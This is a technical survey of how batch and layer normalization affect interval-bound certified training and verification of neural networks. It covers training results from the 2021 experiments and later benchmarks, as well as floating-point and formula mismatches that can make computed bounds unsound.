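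Even with clean statistics, there is a mismatch at evaluation because the running averages come partly from earlier weights. In the example, suppose the stored mean is 0.2 when the current batch mean is 0.5. The range of the first two inputs is then [−1, 0.2] instead of [−1.6, −0.4], which makes two inactive units unstable. Mao and colleagues avoid the lag by recomputing the statistics from the training data for testing. This takes little compute because it needs only clean passes.

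### The width factor

Batch normalization maps a range [l, u] of z to a range of width

(|γ|/σ)(u − l).

Normalization widens the bounds when σ is below |γ| and narrows them when σ is above |γ|. Since γ normally starts at 1, the layer initially widens the bounds wherever the clean values have a standard deviation below 1. In the example, it widens them by a factor of 2.

As at inference, the factor doesn't change how loose the bounds are in relative terms. During training, σ also scales with the weights in front of the normalization layer, so shrinking them can't tighten the bounds. Halving W halves both |W|ρ and σ, so the normalized radius stays the same, apart from the effect of ε. Shi and colleagues add a penalty on wide bounds during warmup, and they make the related point that without batch normalization, training may satisfy this penalty trivially by making the network's outputs small.

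Shi and colleagues measure how bounds grow through a network by the difference gain, which is the average interval width at one layer divided by the average width at the previous layer. Without normalization, the gain for random weights is (n/2) times the average absolute weight, where n is the number of inputs per unit. The widely used Xavier initialization gives a gain of √n/4, which is about 45 for the largest layer in their experiments (n = 32,768). Their own initialization draws weights with standard deviation √(2π)/n, which makes the gain 1.

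They derived this without batch normalization, and normalization changes the picture. Suppose the normalized values are roughly normal with standard deviation 1. After ReLU, their standard deviation is about 0.58 and the average interval radius has halved. For random weights of any scale, the next normalized radius is then larger by a factor of about

(√(2/π)/2)·√n/0.58 ≈ 0.68√n,

or 23 for n = 1,152. So batch normalization doesn't prevent the explosion at the start of training, and no rescaling of the weights can.

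Shi and colleagues found that their initialization reduced the growth of bound widths even with batch normalization after every hidden layer. They tested it on CNN-7, a seven-layer convolutional network, and recorded the logarithm of the average bound width at the last layer divided by the width at the input. In the first epoch it was 16.29 with the usual initialization and 11.56 with theirs. By the last epoch in the comparison, the figures were 11.90 and 11.24. If the logarithm is natural, the usual initialization gave a ratio about 110 times as large at first and about twice as large at the end.

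The early difference probably comes from the first training steps. In the layer with 32,768 inputs, the new initialization gives weights a typical size of 0.00008. The optimizer, Adam, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate of 0.0005 in its first step, so a single step can almost entirely replace the initial weights. The measurement also compares two initializations, both with batch normalization, so it doesn't isolate how much the normalization loosens the bounds.

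The absolute width of the bounds is a poor guide to how hard a network is to certify. In their 2023 study of IBP training, Mao and colleagues use propagation tightness, the exact output radius divided by the radius from layer-by-layer intervals. Batch normalization scales each unit's interval radius by |γ|/σ. If this factor is the same for every unit, it cancels from the ratio. Unequal factors change how much each hidden unit contributes to the output radii. For two linear layers, Mao and colleagues prove that the ratio is 1 for every output exactly when, for each input and output, the products of weights along all connecting paths have the same sign, ignoring zeros. Positive factors can't change those signs, so batch normalization can't affect whether this condition holds unless some γ is negative or zero.

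### The evidence from 2021

Before 2021, certified networks had batch normalization in some layers or none. Shi and colleagues added it after every convolutional and fully connected hidden layer, mainly because IBP training tends to make ReLU units inactive. This happens because an inactive unit always outputs 0, so its interval bounds are exact, while an active unit passes on its whole interval. A network with too many inactive units has little capacity left. Batch normalization subtracts the mean, which moves the intervals back towards 0 and leaves more units active.

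The experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with CNN-7 and r = 8/255. The verified error is the share of test images for which the verifier can't prove the correct class.

| Training | Verified error, 70 epochs | Verified error, 160 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| IBP, no batch normalization | 70.18% | 69.43% |
| IBP, after convolutions only | 71.12% | 69.21% |
| IBP, after every hidden layer | 69.88% | 67.01% |
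| The same, with the new initialization and warmup penalties | 68.81% | 65.58% |

Applying batch normalization to every hidden layer lowers the verified error by 2.4 points with 160 training epochs, but by only 0.3 points with 70. With 70 epochs, normalizing the convolutions alone makes the result worse. Normalizing the fully connected layer matters most at 160 epochs, though it is only one of six hidden layers. The results are averages over five runs, with standard deviations between 0.10 and 0.42 points.

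A second experiment separated the subtraction of the mean from the division by the standard deviation, again with 160 epochs.

| Batch normalization | Active units | Inactive units | Standard error | Verified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither step | 7.4% | 90.6% | 57.4% | 69.9% |
| Mean only | 13.5% | 84.7% | 55.4% | 68.1% |
| Division only | 16.9% | 80.4% | 54.4% | 67.8% |
| Both | 21.3% | 75.9% | 51.7% | 65.6% |

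Each step helps on its own, and their combined gain is roughly the sum of the two. Why the division activates more units is less clear, since scaling a range can't move it across 0. Shi and colleagues conjecture that the division makes optimization easier, so training relies less on switching units off to reduce the loss.

The last row matches the full method in the first table, so the other rows presumably also include the new initialization and the warmup penalties. If so, those two additions don't help without batch normalization, since 69.9% is no better than plain IBP's 69.4%. With batch normalization, they improve the result by 1.4 points.

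Batch normalization also helps CROWN-IBP, which combines interval and linear bounds during warmup. Adding it lowered verified error from 68.02% to 66.93%. In a version that needs less computation because it bounds the loss directly instead of each class margin, it lowered the error from 76.11% to 68.8%.

Together, the changes greatly shortened training. Earlier work trained for 800 to 3,200 epochs on CIFAR-10 because a fast warmup made training unstable.

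| Method, CIFAR-10, r = 8/255 | Epochs | Verified error |
|---|---|---|
| IBP, Gowal and colleagues | 3,200 | 68.44% |
| CROWN-IBP, 2020 version | 3,200 | 66.94% |
| CROWN-IBP, as accelerated by the auto_LiRPA developers | 2,000 | 66.62% |
| IBP with full batch normalization only | 160 | 67.01% |
| Full method of Shi and colleagues, average | 160 | 65.58% |
| Full method of Shi and colleagues, best run | 160 | 65.03% |

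Plain IBP with full batch normalization came within 0.4 points of the 2,000-epoch result in less than a tenth of the epochs. The comparison is inexact because the older networks differ slightly and their results come from single runs. The full method took about 9,500 seconds on one graphics processor, while the 2,000-epoch run took about 52,000 seconds on four graphics processors. On TinyImageNet, with 200 classes and r = 1/255, the verified error was 82.36% after 80 epochs, compared with 84.14% for an 800-epoch run.

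Two other methods published at about the same time reached 65.08% and 64.90% on CIFAR-10 by changing the activation function or the type of unit, and trained for 3,200 and 800 epochs respectively. Batch normalization reached a similar level with much less computation.

### Libraries and benchmarks since 2023

Later work has kept the architecture. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) describes CNN-7 as the de facto standard for evaluating certified training. Since 2021, the main changes have been to the loss. SABR computes interval bounds only for a small box around an attacked input, and MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the IBP loss and the loss at an attacked input. Neither is a sound upper bound on the worst-case loss, but both give better results than plain IBP at small radii.

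These methods combine several passes per step, which makes errors in the statistics more likely. Mao and colleagues report two faults in published code for certified training but do not name the programs.

When a batch doesn't fit in memory, the program splits it into parts and adds up their gradients. The code then wrongly normalizes each part with its own statistics, so a large batch no longer gives stable statistics. In the example, a part containing only the first two inputs has z = 0 twice and a standard deviation of 0. The factor |γ|/σ becomes 1/√ε, or 316 for ε = 10⁻⁵, and the radius of 0.3 becomes 95. Real batches are larger and the error is less extreme, but it has the same direction because small samples underestimate the variance on average. The new library computes the statistics from a clean pass over the whole batch before splitting it.

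The other fault is that the program uses running statistics for the attack and the robust loss but batch statistics for the ordinary loss. The two losses are then computed on different networks that share the same parameters. This rules out training on a weighted sum of the losses, so earlier implementations had to put all the weight on the robust loss. Mao and colleagues fixed the statistics once per batch, which let them tune this weight, and found that reducing it greatly improved both ordinary and certified accuracy at small radii.

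It is hard to say how much the corrections contribute. Mao and colleagues take their results as proof that setting the statistics properly is important, but they also say that its effect can't be formally separated from that of tuning. They give one direct comparison, for IBP on handwritten digits at r = 0.3. The published certified accuracy was 93.1%, and their code reached 93.18% with the same settings and 93.8% after tuning. The corrected code accounts for less than a tenth of a point here, though the published figure was the best of three runs and theirs came from one. They also report an advantage over the best earlier code on a smaller network with equal settings, but that advantage could come from any of the differences between the two programs.

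Shi and colleagues' plain IBP method has held up well under retuning. The table gives ordinary accuracy followed by certified accuracy.

| Data and radius | Shi and colleagues | Mao and colleagues | Kaulen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 66.84%, 52.85% | 67.49%, 55.99% | 69.18%, 55.99% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 48.94%, 34.97% | 48.51%, 35.28% | 50.98%, 35.35% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 25.92%, 17.87% | 26.77%, 19.82% | 32.12%, 21.60% |

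Part of the gain comes from the verifier, because Shi and colleagues certified with intervals alone while the later studies used complete verifiers. All three studies also tuned on the test set. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on separate validation images, CIFAR-10 results were almost always worse, so the published figures are somewhat optimistic.

At r = 8/255, MTL-IBP has the best certified accuracy for CNN-7 in these comparisons. It reaches 35.44%, less than half a percentage point above the 2021 result. Progress has been much larger at small radii. At 2/255, Kaulen and colleagues report 64.54% for MTL-IBP.

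Mao and colleagues also found evidence against part of the explanation from 2021. On handwritten digits at r = 0.1, networks trained with MTL-IBP and with TAPS, another mixed method, had more inactive units than those trained with plain IBP, but they scored higher on both kinds of accuracy. So a high share of inactive units is not harmful in itself. At r = 0.3, the same two methods kept more units active than IBP did. Batch normalization clearly lowered the verified error in the 2021 experiments, but the balance of active and inactive units may be only part of the reason.

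These later studies compare losses and settings with the normalization already in place, so most of the direct evidence for its benefit still comes from the 2021 ablations.

New training losses continue to raise the question of which inputs to compute normalization statistics from. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) combines the IBP loss with a term that trains a student network to match an adversarially trained teacher. The teacher receives clean inputs, and the student receives attacked ones. The basic loss doesn't use the student's output on clean inputs, so computing the student's statistics from clean inputs would require an extra forward pass just for that purpose.

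### Layer normalization in the loss

Layer normalization avoids these questions, because each example supplies its own statistics, but the explosion described earlier enters the loss.

In the example with x₀ = (3, 1, −1, −3), the interval upper bound on y₁ was (c₁⁰ + R)/√(L + ε). Its derivative with respect to L, the lower bound on the variance, is

−½(c₁⁰ + R)/(L + ε)^(3/2).

| r | L | Upper bound on y₁ | Derivative with respect to L |
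|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.56 | 2.34 | −0.46 |
| 1 | 1.125 | 4.24 | −1.9 |
| 1.9 | 0.011 | 55 | −2,400 |
| 2 | 0 | 1,897 | −95,000,000 |

If y₁ counts against the correct class, a bound of 1,897 gives a loss of about that size, while guessing uniformly among ten classes gives 2.3.

The weights affect L only through the distances of the centred ranges from 0. Let d be that distance for c₁ and c₄. Just below r = 2, the other two ranges contain 0 and L = d²/2. As d shrinks, the slope of the bound with respect to d grows like 1/d² and peaks at about 160,000 when d = √ε. The slope drops to 0 at d = 0 and stays 0 while every centred range contains 0. So the gradient is enormous just before the explosion, and afterwards it does not show how to raise L again.

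Training code usually limits the damage by clipping, which scales down any gradient longer than a threshold. Shi and colleagues and Mao and colleagues both use a threshold of 10. If one example contributes a gradient of length 160,000, clipping divides every other example's contribution by about 16,000, and the step depends almost entirely on that one example.

Once L is 0, the remaining gradient acts on the numerator, which training can reduce by shrinking earlier weights. At r = 2, multiplying all four inputs and their radii by 0.001 reduces the interval bound from 1,897 to 1.9. The clean output falls only from 1.34 to 0.77, because it barely depends on scale until the variance is comparable to ε. Shrinking the inputs further makes the denominator almost constant at √ε, so the layer becomes nearly affine. IBP training might therefore turn standard layer normalization into something close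 to the variance-free form. This follows from the arithmetic, but no experiment described here tests it.

A slow warmup might prevent the problem, because while r is small, L is positive and the gradient pushes the weights to keep centred entries far from 0 relative to their ranges. But in a deep network the explosion can start at a very small radius.

Tighter bounds would make the gradient much smaller. With the exact minimum variance of 0.5 at r = 2, the derivative is −8.5 instead of −95 million. The ceiling of |γ_i|√(n − 1) from Zhang and colleagues would also keep the loss finite. But wherever the ceiling applies, the bound no longer depends on the layer's input, so only shrinking γ_i can reduce it. Tighter bounds also don't always improve training. Mao and colleagues note that training with linear relaxations often produces worse networks than training with intervals. Earlier work attributes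 this to a loss that is less smooth and more sensitive to changes in the weights.

Another option, modeled on batch normalization, is to divide the interval bounds by the clean denominator √(σ² + ε) at x₀. The width factor is then |γ_i|/√(σ² + ε), which doesn't become very large unless the clean variance is tiny. Unlike with batch normalization, this isn't sound for the finished network, because the attacker can change the denominator. Training can still use an unsound loss, as SABR and MTL-IBP do, but the final verifier would have to bound the real division.

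### Which normalization certified transformers use

The benchmarks discussed above train convolutional networks with batch normalization, so they provide no evidence about layer normalization. A single search in late 2026, limited to preprints from 2025 onwards, found no certified training of a network with the full division. The search was too narrow to show that nobody has done it, particularly because auto_LiRPA has supported certified training on general networks since 2020.

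The transformers in published verification studies mostly use the variance-free form, but verifying a network after training doesn't show how certified training would behave. The variance-free form removes the exploding gradient, but centring can still widen the intervals in IBP training. An interval pass that treats centring as a separate layer multiplies the radius by 2(1 − 1/n) for a layer of width n, which is nearly 2 when n is large. Batch normalization doesn't change the radius when it centres, because it subtracts a constant. Over 12 layers that each double the radius, centring alone would widen the intervals about 4,000-fold. Merging each centring step into the next weight matrix avoids most of this, because subtracting a row's average from its weights barely changes the sum of their absolute values when that average is close to 0.

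## What can make a computed normalization bound wrong?

The bounds described so far assume exact arithmetic and a known formula for the layer. A program that computes them works with rounded numbers, and it may contain safeguards or use a slightly different formula. Its result can then fail to bound the deployed network's output even if the mathematics is correct. Normalization makes such errors more damaging because a small error becomes a large error in the output when the denominator is near zero.

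### A negative variance

In the example with x₀ = (3, 1, −1, −3), the zonotope's lower bound on the variance was 5 − 4r. At r = 1.26 this is −0.04, although the true minimum is about 1.51. Floating-point arithmetic returns NaN ("not a number") for the square root of a negative number, and any greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN is false. If the margin's lower bound becomes NaN as a result, code that certifies an input when the bound is above 0 will refuse, which is safe. But code that certifies unless the bound is 0 or less will certify the input without a valid bound.

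Some functions also hide NaNs. In C, fmax returns the other argument if one is NaN, so fmax(NaN, 0.1) is 0.1, which looks like an ordinary lower bound on a denominator.

The sound repair is to replace a negative lower bound on the variance with 0 before adding ε. The true variance is never negative, so this removes only values that no input produces. The chord and tangent then need to bound the square root only from ε upwards.

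### A floor under the denominator

A lower bound of √ε on the denominator D makes the output bound very large, so a programmer may replace it with a larger constant. If the code never lets the lower bound on D drop below 0.1, the upper bound on y₁ at r = 2 falls from 1,897 to 60. This bound happens to be sound because D is at least 0.707 throughout that box, but the code has not proved that D is at least 0.1.

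If the input is 100 times smaller, (0.03, 0.01, −0.01, −0.03), with r = 0.01 and ε = 10⁻⁵, the largest c₁ is 0.045, so the code returns an upper bound of 0.045/0.1 = 0.45. A verifier with this floor would "prove" that y₁ stays below 1, but y₁ is 1.33 at the centre of the box, where D is only 0.0226. Without the floor, chained intervals give a correct upper bound of 4.07.

Running the network at the centre of the box exposes this error. But other boxes may contain only a few inputs with D below the floor, and a handful of tests can easily miss them. The sampled error term that Zhang and colleagues use for later layers carries a similar risk.

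A floor is sound if it is at most √ε, or if the verifier has proved it for the box. Since D moves by at most r, a floor of 0.0226 − 0.01 = 0.0126 is valid here and lowers the upper bound to 3.58. The floor of 0.1 would also be sound if the deployed network applied it, but that network would compute a different function.

### A different stabilizer

A computed bound can be wrong if the verified model and the deployed one use different values of ε or add ε at different points in the formula. For example, *Numerical stability analysis of large language models* (Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues, 2025) adds ε to the sum of the squared centred entries instead of their mean. This is equivalent to dividing ε by the number of entries in the usual formula, so with 4,096 entries the smallest possible denominator is 64 times smaller.

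The table shows the effect for four entries, at the input (0.003, 0.001, −0.001, −0.003).

| Formula for the denominator | Smallest possible value | y₁ |
|---|---|---|
| √(σ² + ε), ε = 10⁻⁵ | 0.0032 | 0.77 |
| √(σ² + ε/n), ε = 10⁻⁵ | 0.0016 | 1.10 |
| σ + ε, ε = 10⁻⁵ | 0.00001 | 1.34 |
| √(σ² + ε), ε = 10⁻¹² | 0.000001 | 1.34 |

Chained intervals prove that y₁ is at most 0.83 for the first formula at r = 0.0001. The other three formulas give a y₁ above 0.83 at the centre of the box. But all four give 1.34 at x₀ = (3, 1, −1, −3), so comparing them on ordinary inputs would not reveal the mismatch.

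Verifying with the smaller ε by default isn't safe either. With ε = 10⁻¹², interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of 1.20 on y₁, but the network outputs 0.77 when it runs with ε = 10⁻⁵. If the exact value is unknown, a verifier can treat ε as a range, adding its smallest value to the lower bound on the variance and its largest value to the upper bound. With a range from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁵, the bounds on y₁ are [0.72, 1.50], which contain all four outputs.

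The value of ε can also vary between layers of the same network. *Numerical Fragility in Transformers* (Baek, 2026) describes a method that raises ε during training in the layers where rounding is likely to do the most damage, up to a cap of 0.005 or 0.01, and never lowers it again. A verifier that applied the library's default everywhere would check a different network from the one that training produced.

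### Rounding

The result of floating-point addition depends on the order of the terms. In an example from *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ evaluates to 0 instead of 1 in double precision with rounding towards minus infinity, because 2⁵³ + 1 has no exact representation. Subtracting first would give the correct answer.

Users don't always control the order of operations. *TAO* (2025), a protocol for checking that a remote computer ran a network correctly, lists merged operations and the scheduling of parallel work among the reasons identical runs give different results. It accepts results within a tolerance set for each operation, based partly on percentiles of measured errors. A percentile leaves out the largest errors, so a verifier couldn't use such a tolerance as a sound bound.

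Folding batch normalization into the weights also reorders the arithmetic. Computing W' = (γ/σ)W takes an addition, a square root, a division and a multiplication, and each result is rounded. In single precision, which keeps about seven significant digits, the relative error of a folded weight is at most about 2 × 10⁻⁷. For the folded weights [3, −1.5] and inputs between 0 and 1, this changes the output by at most a millionth, and a verifier can widen the output range by that amount to account for the error.

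The difference grows if a unit has a tiny stored variance. Suppose γ/σ = 100, and z and μ are near 1,000. Neighbouring single-precision numbers are about 0.00006 apart near 1,000 and 0.008 apart near 100,000. The separate layer rounds z by up to 0.00003 and multiplies that error by 100, giving 0.003. The folded layer subtracts two numbers near 100,000, each off by up to 0.004. Neither version is clearly better, but a margin of 0.001 proved for one doesn't carry over to the other.

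Large reciprocals cause the same trouble inside the verifier. With ε = 10⁻¹² and r = 2, the range for σ² + ε in the running example is [10⁻¹², 26]. The chord above 1/√t starts at 1,000,000 and should end at 0.196. Its exact slope is about −38,461.5309, which single precision rounds to −38,461.53125. At t = 26 the computed line is therefore

1,000,000 − 38,461.53125 · 26 = 0.1875,

which lies below the curve it should bound from above. Rounding the intercept up and the slope towards zero would keep the line sound. Double precision makes the error much smaller but doesn't remove it.

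Rounding can make the deployed layer inaccurate too. If all four entries equal 1,000, every output should be 0. But if rounding puts the mean one step too high, at 1,000.00006, each centred entry is computed as −0.00006. Each output is then −0.019 with ε = 10⁻⁵ and almost −1 with ε = 10⁻¹². Exact outputs sum to 0, but in the second case the computed outputs sum to nearly −4, so a verifier that relied on the exact sum would be wrong about the running program.

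Attackers can exploit errors like these. George and colleagues cite 2020 work by Jia and Rinard that used numerical error to refute robustness claims. One defence is to prove a margin above 2η, where η is the most that rounding can move any score. This guarantees the same decision in the deployed program, but the verifier needs a trustworthy value for η.

### What the rounding analyses prove

Budzinskiy and colleagues study both forms of normalization in a worst-case analysis of transformer inference. They prove that RMSNorm is forward stable for every input, so rounding inside the layer causes only a small error relative to the output. This is because RMSNorm only adds squares, which are never negative and so can't cancel. Layer normalization subtracts the mean first, which can cancel most of the leading digits, as it did with the four entries of 1,000.

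Their analysis of layer normalization focuses on vectors with one massive outlier, which are common in language models. For these vectors, the error depends on the size of the other entries.

Sensitivity to changes in the input is separate from stability under rounding. Budzinskiy and colleagues compare condition numbers, which measure how much a small relative change in the input grows in the output, and find that neither RMSNorm nor layer normalization is strictly better. With Euclidean length and equal scales γ_i, the condition number of RMSNorm is always 1. For layer normalization with at least three entries, it is the root mean square of the entries divided by σ, which is never below 1 and is 4.6 for (13, 11, 9, 7). Their finding must therefore depend on unequal scales or a different measure of size.

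The bound for a whole transformer depends on the size of the weights and on how fast the residual stream grows. It leaves out bias terms. It also assumes the worst case for every rounding step, so it is conservative compared with typical behaviour.

Baek treats only layer normalization and leaves RMSNorm to future work, but makes the role of ε explicit. Leaving β aside, the length of the error vector is at most

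u · max |γ_i| · (ε + 2σ²)/(σ² + ε)^(3/2) · a‖x‖,

plus terms of order u². Here u is the relative rounding error of one operation, about 6 × 10⁻⁸ in single precision, ‖x‖ is the Euclidean length of the input, and a is a constant that depends on the software and the width of the layer. The fraction shrinks as ε grows. It is about 0.89 at the running example's centre, where σ² = 5, and 316 if the variance is 0 and ε = 10⁻⁵.

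For the example with four entries of 1,000, the formula with γ = 1 and a = 1 gives 0.038, close to the error vector's length of 0.039. With ε = 10⁻¹² it gives 119 instead of the actual 2, because the neglected terms are no longer small.

Baek doesn't give a value for a, so the formula can't supply η for a proof, but it can rank layers by risk. In 18 reduced-precision runs on GPT-2, the resulting score had an average correlation of 0.37 with the measured difference from single precision. Raising ε in the layers the method selected reduced the largest difference during training to 0.0031, compared with 0.0085 when the same number of changes were made in random layers. That comparison used three random seeds.

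### Bounds checked in Lean

Proof assistants can rule out some of these mistakes. LeanCert's interval version of layer normalization comes with a theorem that if each real input lies in its given interval, each exact output lies in its computed interval. The theorem assumes that the input and interval lists have equal length and that the precision setting meets a simple condition. Every set of layer parameters must also include a proof that ε is positive.

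LeanCert computes with rounded binary fractions, and separate lemmas prove that its rounded sums and products still contain the exact results. Such a proof would fail for the chord that fell below its curve. But the theorem compares the intervals with the layer's formula over the real numbers, so it doesn't cover rounding in the deployed network or a deployed ε that differs from the verified one.

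The documentation calls the core mathematical argument complete but mentions remaining complexity in tracking list positions. Anyone relying on the theorem should have Lean print the axioms it depends on, because an unfinished proof step would appear there.

A second version, LeanCert's *Affine Arithmetic LayerNorm for ML*, uses affine arithmetic, which tracks shared noise terms as a zonotope does. Its documentation claims that each centred entry gets a range close to 0 in the earlier example of inputs in [0.9, 1.1]. But separate input intervals don't specify that the entries move together, so sound code has to give each entry its own noise term. In a wide layer, the bounds on the centred entries are then little tighter than those from plain intervals.

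The documentation for this version lists lemmas for centring, the variance, the root, the reciprocal and the products, but no finished theorem for the whole layer. Combining the lemmas requires a proof that the variance plus ε is positive, and the affine bounds may be too loose to provide one. In the running example, the zonotope bound of 5 − 4r is too loose once r exceeds about 1.25.

LeanCert also applies the affine version in a simplified transformer block without attention. It converts the result back to plain intervals after each normalization, so the second normalization receives no information about how its inputs vary together. The interval code for the activation function GELU loosens the ranges further because it allows tanh to take any value from −1 to 1. An input of exactly 3 therefore gives the output range [0, 3], while the true output is close to 3.

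TorchLean's example goes further in one respect, by including a softmax step like the one in attention. LeanDojo's *TransformerEncoderVerify* defines a small fixed network with softmax, layer normalization, residual additions and a two-layer feed-forward part. A Python script writes interval bounds to a file, and a Lean program checks them for a box around a fixed input. The weights are preset rather than trained.

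The program does this check in Lean's ordinary floating-point numbers, and its documentation gives no theorem that a successful check implies a bound over the real numbers. The check can catch a wrong formula or a corrupted file, but it is itself subject to rounding error. LeanDojo describes the example mainly as a way to test certificate checking on more kinds of operations.

TorchLean as a whole has the tools to go further. George and colleagues define a network once and interpret it over real numbers, finite-precision numbers or intervals, and they provide a model of rounding for use in proofs. A theorem about layer normalization could therefore relate the exact formula to the rounded calculation, but the proof would still not cover the GPU code for normalization.
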